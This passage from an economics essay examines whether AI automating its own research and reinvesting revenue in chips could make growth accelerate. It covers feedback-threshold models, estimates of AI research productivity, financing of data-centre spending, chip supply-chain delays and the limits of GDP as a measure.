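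The effect is large even when the rounds are fairly short. If the economy in the example with c at 1.3 and growth of 30% reinvests only once a year, its growth still accelerates but never becomes infinite. Output grows about 50-fold in ten years, compared with 2,000-fold under the continuous formula, and about 100-fold in eleven years, compared with more than four-million-fold.

Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord illustrates this with a model Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI systems take over the work behind Moore's law and each doubling of chip speed doubles the speed at which they work. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of improving chips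 and the time needed to produce each new generation. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that growth would accelerate while machines replace people in the loop, settle at a faster exponential rate once the loop is as short as it can get, and eventually level off.

If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, the quantity would remain finite at every date, even though the early figures look like the start of hyperbolic growth. Ord concludes that returns observed over a limited period cannot settle whether a process would reach infinity at a finite date. They can show that growth has accelerated, which matters more for most economic purposes.

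### Feedback through chips, software and output

The three-equation model has only one kind of technology, with a β of 3.1. Computing has improved far more easily than the rest of the economy, and a compute loop would direct much of its research there. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models a network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive and higher output funds more research. In this network model, growth accelerates if the technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

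A version with four sectors shows where the feedback comes from. Effective compute is the number of chips, times the performance of each chip, times the efficiency of the software. The automation share, f, is now the fraction of a sector's tasks that machines perform. People do the rest, their number is constant, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If effective compute grows by 1%, the work done in a sector therefore grows by f%. Some of the growth in each sector then feeds back into effective compute.

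The feedback through production has strength f_Y. The extra work raises output by f_Y%, and if the economy invests a constant share of its output, the number of chips eventually rises by the same percentage. This is the accumulation loop of the previous section, and on its own its strength reaches one only when machines do all the work.

The feedback from software research is f_S/β_S. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates in which the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind them both roughly triple every year. Efficiency has therefore roughly doubled each time effort doubled, which corresponds to a β_S of about 1.

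Research on hardware passes back f_H/β_H. With the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chips, this is 5f_H, by far the largest contribution. General research, which covers the rest of the economy, passes back 1.5f_A/β_A, or about 0.48f_A. The factor of 1.5 arises because better technology also leads to more buildings and ordinary machines, which have an exponent of one third. Growth accelerates if

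f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + 1.5f_A/β_A > 1

The table gives the automation share at which this happens, assuming that the share is the same in every sector listed and zero elsewhere.

| Sectors with automation | Feedback if machines did everything there | Share needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.0 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 5.0 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6.0 | 17% |
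| All research and production | 7.5 | 13% |
| All research and production, with β for chips at 1 | 3.5 | 29% |

For f to reach the 13% threshold, doubling effective compute must raise the amount of research and production by about 9% with the same number of people. This is more demanding than having computers do a good deal of routine work, as they already do in most offices and laboratories. Spreadsheets took over many hours of arithmetic, but twice as many computers running spreadsheets would hardly produce more research.

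The low threshold also depends heavily on chips continuing to improve as easily as they have in the past. If their β were 1, like that of software, more than twice as much automation would be needed. And an economy slightly above the threshold would accelerate slowly. Suppose effective compute is growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year and the economy has settled into its long-run pattern. The formula then reaches infinity after about 65 years with 15% automation in all four sectors, and after 16 years with 20%.

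Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which machines do all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches infinity within six years. In the four-sector version, software research alone then contributes 1.0, which would give exponential growth. The small amount of automation outside software adds 0.25 from hardware research, 0.05 from production and 0.02 from general research, bringing the total to 1.32, which makes growth accelerate.

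The total depends heavily on β for software. If that β were 1.5 instead of 1, software's contribution would fall to 0.67 and the total to 0.99, so growth would slow down. Published estimates of β for software are far too imprecise to rule this out. The simulation's most demanding assumption is that machines can do all software research, and it does not include an estimate of when they will be able to.

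### How much AI must speed up its own development

Nobody can observe directly what share of research tasks machines perform. Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach and ask how strongly one generation of AI models helps to build the next. They speak of self-sustaining acceleration when capabilities grow at a rising rate although outside inputs, such as the number of researchers, stay the same. Their condition for an economy that reinvests in compute is

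mq/(1 − φ) + y(t + d) + qy(e + k)/(1 − φ) > 1

Every letter stands for an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms raise the capability of AI models (q), and more capable models speed up work on algorithms (m). The elasticity φ, which is below one, measures how much past progress in algorithms helps or hinders further progress. The first of the sum's three terms describes a loop within software research that needs no additional money.

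The other two terms involve money. More capable models raise output (y), and output pays for training compute and data, which raise capability (t and d). This loop can work without new algorithms. Output also pays for compute to run experiments and to run AI researchers, which speeds up work on algorithms (e and k). If better AI had no effect on output, y would be zero and only the software loop would remain.

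Output can mean a country's GDP or the revenue of one AI company. A company can buy more chips as its revenue grows, without much effect on their price, even if total output barely changes. An entire economy can't get more chips by diverting them from other buyers, so a loop that accelerates a company's revenue growth is weak evidence that the same loop would accelerate growth in the economy.

Cunningham and colleagues have data only for the first term. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many AI benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, as much as doubling training compute. Research effort and efficiency have grown at the same rate, so one doubling of efficiency can bring about the next only if it doubles research effort. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

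To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the software loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

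They think the 9% is, if anything, too high, because it comes from a survey in which people judged their own productivity. A survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers. A twofold gain would work out to about 4% per point. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each additional point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on AI-assisted coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

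The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list several figures for progress in algorithms, including one of tenfold a year that counts every stage of development and not only the initial training. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the software loop, at 9%, would already be above it. If efficiency instead grows 2.5-fold a year, as another listed estimate has it, the threshold is 18%. The calibration is good evidence that the loop has been strengthening, but it doesn't show with any confidence whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

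Even if the software loop accelerates, it might have little effect on economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output. Only the narrow ones enter the software loop. AI might therefore improve faster and faster at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at messier work. The researchers think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Effective compute would then grow faster than output, which provides the money for more chips.

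Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose an AI system spends half its computing time on each of two necessary steps, and automated research can improve only one of them. Even if that step became infinitely fast, the system would run only twice as fast. Early gains would look like acceleration and then run out. Some parts of AI development also have fixed limits. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed can at most double its performance.

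### Experiments and data

AI research needs chips as well as researchers, whether human or artificial, because most ideas have to be tested. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other work whose results did not go directly into a product. If a million AI researchers had only enough chips for a thousand, most of them would be of little use.

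How serious this is depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments, for example by picking better ones or running them at a smaller scale. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 by looking at how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and compute when relative prices changed. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

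Suppose the number of experiments alone set the pace of software research, and better software did not reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Software would then improve only as fast as physical computing capacity grows. In the four-sector version, using the scenario of the six-year simulation with 5% automation in the other sectors, the feedback would add up to only 0.65, and growth would no longer accelerate. Acceleration would require about 8% automation in those sectors. This assumption is extreme, since better software surely lets some experiments run with less computing power. But the result shows that a shortage of experiments would make the loop depend on the supply of chips, even if machines did all the research.

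Training compute may limit progress in a similar way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues find that better algorithms have multiplied efficiency by about 2.5 a year in the largest training runs but by only 1.5 in small ones. If new algorithms help mainly at a larger scale, they will help much less once compute stops growing. However, researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large training runs because compute was growing. With fixed compute they might have looked for different ones, in which case the historical record understates what they could find.

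Data could be a further constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia (2025) for the possibility that a lack of good data holds AI back, and for an opposing feedback in which economic growth generates data that make AI better. In a closed loop, data would count as an accumulable input if companies could buy or generate more of them as revenue grew. This seems realistic for programming exercises, which a computer can produce and mark in large numbers, but much less so for records of how a medical treatment worked out ten years later. Researchers also disagree about how much past progress consisted of better data. Beren Millidge attributes most progress in algorithms to it, while Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most new algorithms helped models learn more from the data they had.

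All three constraints are more serious for a loop confined to software than for one that also expands compute. A compute loop produces the chips needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of chips would limit research to the pace at which new ones arrive rather than stop it.

### More researchers and more capable ones

Another difficulty with treating AI research as a single quantity of effort is that it implies enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead models research as a range of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. AI can perform some of them, and people have to do the rest. Progress in AI makes it more efficient, so the same compute does the work of more AI researchers, and more capable, so it can perform a larger share of the tasks.

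Tadepalli shows that with a fixed number of people and chips, growth accelerates only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Very fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. If only efficiency improves, AI systems that do research become plentiful, but the tasks that only people can do still hold research up. If only capability improves, the same amount of compute is spread over more and more tasks, leaving less for each.

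Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed one. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by that of research input. He puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year, which means the compute needed for a given task falls by about 60% annually. He measures research input by the staff of AI companies, which he estimates grows at a rate of 0.86, or 2.4-fold a year. The return is therefore 1.07, barely above the threshold.

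Measuring capability is harder, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's collection, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. He calculates a return of 3.45 for capability, far above one.

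When he varies all inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. He stresses that this is not the probability of acceleration, because the ranges reflect how much published estimates disagree. The finding that efficiency has the lower return is more robust, holding in 80% of cases. Efficiency also accounts for most of the uncertainty. Acceleration occurs in none of the cases in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

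The figure for capability is more doubtful than its size suggests, because it relies on the assumptions that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI and that METR's tasks resemble the work of an AI laboratory. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system never fails at tasks of this kind. Such a system might still lack the originality to choose a research direction.

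The estimated return for efficiency may also be too high because Tadepalli counts only staff as research input and leaves out experiments. Computing capacity has grown even faster than staff, by about 3.3 times a year according to a figure in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. If staff and experiments have contributed equally to past progress, research input has grown at a rate of 1.03 a year and the return for efficiency falls to 0.90, which is too low for acceleration.

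In a closed compute loop, however, the number of chips can grow. More chips can run more AI researchers, just as more efficient software can, so the loop could make up for some of the shortfall in efficiency growth. More training compute would also improve capability, since it accounts for the other 54% of the growth in time horizons on Tadepalli's figures. How much this helps would depend on how quickly the economy could produce and pay for the chips.

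## How much of the loop exists today

All the pieces of a compute loop exist in 2026. Companies buy chips, customers pay for what the chips do, and some of that revenue buys more chips. But the loop does not yet pay for itself. Most of the money for new data centres comes from older businesses, lenders and shareholders.

### Chips and the spending on them

Computing capacity has grown fastest. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Spending has grown more slowly. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Some of this spending has little to do with AI.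 Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounts for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion.

Capacity can grow faster than spending because chips improve. If performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, 84% more money buys about 2.7 times as much computing. Companies may also be moving money from buildings and ordinary servers to AI chips, which could explain the remaining gap to 3.3, but none of these figures is precise enough to be sure.

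The AI investment boom is large by historical standards. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data-centre campus for AI training costs $8.2 billion per 200 megawatts of capacity, about two thirds of it for computing hardware. If American companies build everything they have announced, they will spend around 2.8% of GDP a year until 2032. Railway investment averaged 2.4% of American GDP between 1865 and 1890, and investment in the telecom and fibre boom around 2000 was only 0.8%.

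Van Nieuwerburgh also notes that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all the growth in American GDP in the last quarter of 2025. GDP includes investment, so a new data centre adds to it during construction, whether or not it is ever used. The growth therefore does not show that AI was making the economy more productive.

### Who pays for the chips

In a self-financing loop, customers' payments would cover the cost of running AI and leave enough to buy the next round of chips. The accounts of the four big investors look different. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* relays Financial Times figures on their investment and free cash flow, which is the cash a company has left after running costs and investment. Adding the two gives the cash that each company's business brought in:

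| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Cash from the business | Investment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42 | 76 | −34 |
| Alphabet | 42 | 51 | −9 |
| Meta | 33 | 35 | −2 |
| Microsoft | 64 | 45 | 19 |
| Total | 181 | 207 | −26 |

The four businesses together brought in enough to cover about seven eighths of the investment. A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had $36 billion left after investing.

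Most of this cash comes from businesses that existed before the AI boom. Alphabet had revenue of $127.6 billion in the quarter, including $63 billion from search and related advertising, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Its cloud division, which rents out computing and sells AI services, doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion and made an operating profit of $11.1 billion. Even if all of that profit came from AI, it would cover only 22% of Alphabet's investment. This comparison is rough. The true share could be higher, because the profit figure subtracts depreciation, which uses no cash, and because AI may also bring in some of the advertising revenue. It could also be lower, since part of the cloud profit comes from ordinary storage and computing.

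Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, provides the best figures for a company that sells little besides AI. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion to $17 billion, so growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Some of this revenue comes from outside the AI industry. More than half of the Fortune 500 spent at least $100,000 each with Anthropic over twelve months, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

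Anthropic puts a large part of that revenue back into computing. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses in the nine months were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier. That puts them at about $19 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar of revenue. Most of the $104 billion net loss in the same period reflects changes in the value of convertible notes and similar securities. The operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, so customers paid for nearly all of Anthropic's current costs, including the computing it used.

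They have not paid for its expansion. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Other companies have to build the data centres first and trust that the revenue will follow. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no public credit rating, in effect rent the creditworthiness of the large cloud companies. The cloud companies can borrow cheaply, or sign long leases that a developer can use to get a bank loan.

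Outside money has therefore become important. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares. Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That equals about two fifths of what the four invested in the same months, although the total includes Oracle's bonds and companies also borrow for other purposes.

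Company accounts understate the role of outside investors, because outsiders own some of the data centres that the companies use. Meta owns only 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will rent them once they are finished. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the big cloud companies need for expansion between 2025 and 2028.

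This is common in a young industry, and borrowing can make a loop grow faster than its earnings would allow. But it means that the growth in compute so far reflects investors' expectations of AI more than its earnings.

### The revenue that investors need

Van Nieuwerburgh has also estimated how much AI must earn to justify the spending. According to The Indian Express, he puts American AI investment between 2025 and 2032 at up to about $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP a year, in an October revision of his paper. To earn a 10% return, the American AI sector would need annual revenue of about $3.55 trillion by 2032.

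A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. Suppose two thirds of the $9 trillion goes into hardware with that lifespan and the rest into buildings and power equipment that last twenty years. If everything were in use at once, recovering the money with a 10% return would take about $1.7 trillion a year. If the hardware lasted only three years, it would take $2.8 trillion. These figures exclude electricity, staff and research.

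If the American economy grows by 5% a year including inflation, as Van Nieuwerburgh assumes, $3.55 trillion would be about 8% of its GDP in 2032, though some of the revenue could come from abroad. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, so it would have to nearly double its revenue every year until 2032 to reach the whole sector's target alone. It has recently grown much faster than that, so the target is not absurd. But doubling gets harder as a company grows, and going from $1.8 trillion to $3.6 trillion would mean finding new revenue equal to another 4% of American GDP in a single year.

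The consultancy Bain estimates that more than $4.2 trillion in new revenue is needed over the next five years and doubts that existing markets are big enough to supply it. It concludes that AI companies would have to create entirely new markets, perhaps in robotics or materials. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, says that revolutionary technologies have usually taken 10 to 50 years to raise productivity. Lenders want their money back sooner. Much of the building relies on debt, so Van Nieuwerburgh warns that a modest shortfall in demand could cause much larger losses.

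### How long compute can outgrow the economy

Investment in compute can grow much faster than GDP for a while because it starts small. The four companies' roughly $725 billion is about 0.6% of world output, which is around $120 trillion. If it doubles next year, the additional 0.6% of world output can come from spending less on office buildings, car factories or consumption, so the rest of the economy need not grow any faster.

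This source of growth runs out quickly. Tom's Hardware reported earlier in 2026 that the companies planned to spend 77% more than they had in 2025. If investment kept growing at that rate, it would reach $22 trillion after six years, nearly a fifth of today's world output. Worldwide investment of every kind, including housing, roads and machinery, is only about a quarter of output.

World output will also grow in the meantime, but that makes little difference. If the share starts at 0.6% and cannot go above some maximum, the time until it gets there is

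years = ln(maximum share / 0.6%) / ln((1 + growth of compute investment) / (1 + growth of output))

The table uses this formula and assumes that world output grows by 5% a year in money terms.

| Maximum share of world output | Years if investment grows 77% a year | Years if it grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 7 | 12 |

The choice of maximum matters little. If compute could take 20% of world output instead of 5%, which would be an extraordinary sacrifice, the present pace would last less than three years longer. Once compute reaches its maximum share, investment in it can grow only as fast as output, so continuing at 77% a year would require the world economy to grow by 77% a year. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and broader economic growth among the things that may limit compute.

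Compute would keep growing after that point. If investment grew by 5% a year and chips kept getting 49% better per dollar, the capacity companies could buy would still grow by 56% a year. It could outgrow GDP for as long as chips kept improving. Computing capacity has outgrown GDP for more than half a century, without much visible effect on economic growth.

### Why faster computers left growth near 2%

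According to Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) points out that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but that nobody is 100 million times more productive. That increase works out to about 40% a year, while American income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year.

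Part of the explanation is how GDP growth is calculated. It is an average of the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. If computing accounts for 1% of spending and its quantity grows by 40% a year, it adds 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth. As long as that growth continues and prices fall just fast enough to keep computing's share at 1%, it adds the same 0.4 points every year, however many computers there are. This steady contribution can help keep GDP growth at 2%, but it cannot raise growth further unless computing's share of spending rises.

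Information technology's share of American value added has risen very little, staying between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985, according to slides Jones presented in May 2026. He concludes that rapid price declines have kept the share from rising much. Other parts of production did not improve nearly as fast, and they still earn most of the income. He also raises the possibility that growth would have slowed without computers, and that AI may be the latest of the great inventions that keep growth at 2%.

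Nordhaus looked for the same pattern across all consumer spending, using 89 categories of goods with records back to 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six categories linked to information technology gained share as a group, but he found no consistent relationship between their prices and their shares.

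The AI boom differs from this history in that companies are now spending a rapidly rising share of GDP on computing. If AI revenue rose to 8% of American GDP, it would be well above what all of information technology earns today, even after adjusting for payments to suppliers, which revenue includes and value added does not. Fast-growing compute would then make up a larger share of GDP and could noticeably raise GDP growth. So far, the increase in spending is mainly in investment.

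### Tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus wanted to know whether such a change was under way. He defines an economic singularity as a point after which improvements in information technology make growth rise sharply, and in practice he sets the threshold at 20% a year. The outcome in his model depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital, such as computers and software, and other inputs, chiefly labour. If it is below one, the slow-growing inputs take a rising share of income and better computers eventually stop raising growth. If it is above one, information capital's share rises until it dominates.

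Even then, the change can take a long time. Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth was unremarkable for decades and went, in his words, "off the charts after about 70 years". Hanson points out in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, that, oddly, growth accelerates in this simulation even though innovation never speeds up. Part of the acceleration comes from capital's growing share of income. But growth keeps rising even once that share is close to 100%, because capital is itself a product, so steadily better capital makes more capital at an ever faster rate.

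The model implies several changes that should be visible in economic data beforehand. Nordhaus checked them against American figures up to 2014 or 2015:

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found | Time until 20% growth if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above one | Unclear, close to one | – |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, 1.0% a year since 2000, far below the 1950s | – |
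| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | About 100 years, give or take 20 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No, the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | – |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes, mainly software and other intellectual property | More than 100 years |
| Hidden productivity gains show up outside information technology | No | – |

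The last test addresses the common objection that statistics miss the benefits of free apps and better devices. If statisticians were badly underestimating improvements in the technology that other industries buy, those industries would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this.

Trammell and Korinek report that an update to 2025 was also negative overall. JP Morgan wrote in August 2026 that broad productivity gains in the United States "remain elusive". The AI boom most directly affects the test for information capital. The four companies' planned investment for 2026 is about 1% of the American capital stock of 2019, which Erdil and Besiroglu take to be $70 trillion. Some of the money goes abroad and some replaces old equipment, so at this level of spending information capital's share can rise by at most about one percentage point a year. At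 that rate, it would take most of a century to reach the 80% at which growth takes off in Nordhaus's simulation. It would take far less time if spending kept growing by 77% a year, but spending cannot do that for long unless output accelerates too.

The tests are good evidence that no acceleration had begun by 2025, but much weaker evidence about when one might begin. Nordhaus gets his dates by extending slow trends in a straight line, which assumes that machines will keep replacing people at about the same gradual pace. He sees no reason why the elasticity should stay constant. If AI systems became able to do most jobs within a few years, the elasticity could jump, and a century of data from before the jump would not help predict when it would happen.

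### What GDP measures

All six tests, like the growth models they draw on, use GDP as the measure of success. Philip Trammell, who wrote the review with Korinek, argues in an essay that this can be a mistake, because of two possible technological futures, the one with faster GDP growth isn't necessarily better. He accepts that richer countries usually have higher GDP, and that within a country GDP and prosperity usually rise together, over a few years as well as over centuries.

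His main example is an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People only want so much food, so they spend more and more of their income on music. When music takes 20% of spending, GDP grows by 4.2%. When it takes 80%, GDP grows by 1.8%, and growth eventually approaches 1%. Everyone has as much food as they would have had without music, and has music too, yet the economy without music grows faster and, after a while, has a higher GDP.

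GDP in this example also depends on the economy's history. If all the musicians later stop playing, people have the same food as in the economy that never had music, but their measured GDP is lower. Trammell shows that such contradictions disappear if everybody has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that richer people divide their spending in the same proportions as poorer ones. Real people's tastes are not homothetic, since a billionaire spends a much smaller share of his budget on bread than a poor man does.

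In a more extreme example, Trammell imagines a long series of goods, each of which eventually becomes free and unlimited. Digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* have more or less reached that point, and readers spend their money on new books instead. Production of each good explodes in turn, but by then the good has no weight in GDP, and GDP growth stays constant throughout. Trammell tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth has been steady in rich countries. Transistors fit this account reasonably well.

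He thinks it is natural to expect very fast GDP growth in an economy where machines do everything, but he is extremely unsure. He gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches or human company, permanently holds GDP back before the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. His median guess is that the growth rate peaks at about ten times today's, which is around the 30% a year that counts as explosive, but he doesn't rule out rates many orders of magnitude higher.

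The argument makes "outpace" harder to define. Compute, measured in operations per second, can outpace the economy, as it has since the 1970s, while GDP hardly changes. GDP can grow slowly while people get many new things they value, or quickly because factories make more of what people already have. Trammell suggests choosing a measure that suits the question, such as energy use when asking how fast an economy uses up natural resources.

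GDP is still the fairest measure for comparing a compute loop with the standard growth models, because those models are about output. They avoid Trammell's problem by treating the economy as if it produced a single good, so doubling output can only mean producing twice as much of that good. His argument also does little to support the view that AI has already transformed the economy without GDP showing it, because he says GDP and prosperity usually move together over a few years. The problem becomes serious only once an economy produces very different things from today's, which a closed compute loop might well do after a few doublings.

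## Building chips, factories and robots

In most growth models, saved output becomes working equipment immediately. In late 2026, however, a company that wants more computing capacity often has to wait, because chipmakers and the companies that build their machines have already sold most of what they can produce. A buyer with more money can outbid others, but total computing capacity grows only as fast as this supply chain allows.

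### From an order to working compute

The chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines. A standard EUV machine costs $200 million and the newest type $400 million. By September 2026, the standard machines were almost sold out through 2027 (Reuters, *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*). Delivery takes more than a year (Jacob, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*), and customers are already trying to secure machines for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

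ASML is expanding, but not fast enough for its customers. It aims to ship about 85 standard EUV machines in 2027, 30% more than in 2026, and 110 in 2028, with perhaps another dozen on top. In April 2026 its chief executive promised to use "all possible means" to keep ASML from becoming the industry's bottleneck. Six months later he acknowledged that supply would not meet demand in either 2027 or 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). ASML has begun building a new site in Eindhoven, but the first part will not open until 2029. Until then, it hopes to assemble machines faster and upgrade those its customers already own.

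The machines go into fabrication plants, or fabs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel make the rest, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has joked that he has no more wafers to share with his customers. The company has nearly 20 plants in development, but even TSMC needs well over a year to open one. In October 2026 it announced another fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due 15 to 20 months later, in the first half of 2028, as Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. TSMC has finished constructing its second fab in Arizona, but workers are still moving in and installing the equipment, and volume production won't start until the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

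AI chips also need fast memory. The main makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, depend on the same ASML machines for their advanced chips, so they face the same wait. The shortage has sharply raised memory costs for Nvidia's newest racks. Processors and memory then go through advanced packaging, which connects them so that they work as one unit. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so it has to send chips made in Arizona to Taiwan for this step. Wei says that TSMC's main packaging technology remains in short supply although the company expands capacity considerably every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. Customers who can't wait may turn to Intel for packaging.

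Data centres are easier to build than fabs, and many more companies can build them. Most factories take one to two years to build, and the quickest large ones about six months, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, an analysis of how fast automated industry could grow. Data centres probably fall in the same range. TSMC sent people to the United States to see whether its customers' data centres and power supplies would be ready for the chips, and they came back satisfied. But an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies warns that a lack of power for data centres could reduce demand for ASML's machines.

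Some of these steps overlap because chip makers order machines before the building is finished. Adding computing capacity through a new fab therefore takes about two years if ASML delivers on time, and longer if ASML has to expand first.

The limited growth in lithography machines may matter more than the wait. If shipments keep rising by 30% a year, the number of machines in use will eventually grow at that rate too, doubling every 2.6 years. AI computing capacity has recently grown much faster, by 3.3-fold in a year. Better chip designs explain part of the difference. Chip makers can also get more wafers out of each machine and give AI a larger share of them, but that share can't exceed 100%.

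### How much a delay slows growth

Suppose that an economy's equipment, K, would grow at a rate a if new equipment started working immediately. If it takes T years instead, the equipment that starts working today is what the economy could afford T years ago:

dK/dt = a × K(t − T)

If the economy grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT) at that time. Dividing both sides by today's K gives

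g = a × e^(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because the effect of a delay depends on how fast the economy grows. In a fast-growing economy, the equipment that arrives today was funded when the economy was much smaller. If a is 50% a year and the delay is two years, the economy grows at 28% a year. At that rate, it was 57% of its present size two years ago, and 57% of 50% is 28%.

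Erdil and Besiroglu treat delay differently in an appendix. In their version some equipment arrives early and some late, so that actual investment gradually catches up with what savers have paid for. If T is the average delay, steady growth then satisfies

g = a / (1 + gT)

| Delay (years) | Growth if everything takes exactly that long | Growth if that is the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
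| 1 | 35% | 37% |
| 2 | 28% | 31% |
| 4 | 21% | 25% |
| 10 | 13% | 18% |

Growth is higher in the last column because earnings from equipment that arrives early begin to pay for more equipment, which adds more to growth than late arrivals take away.

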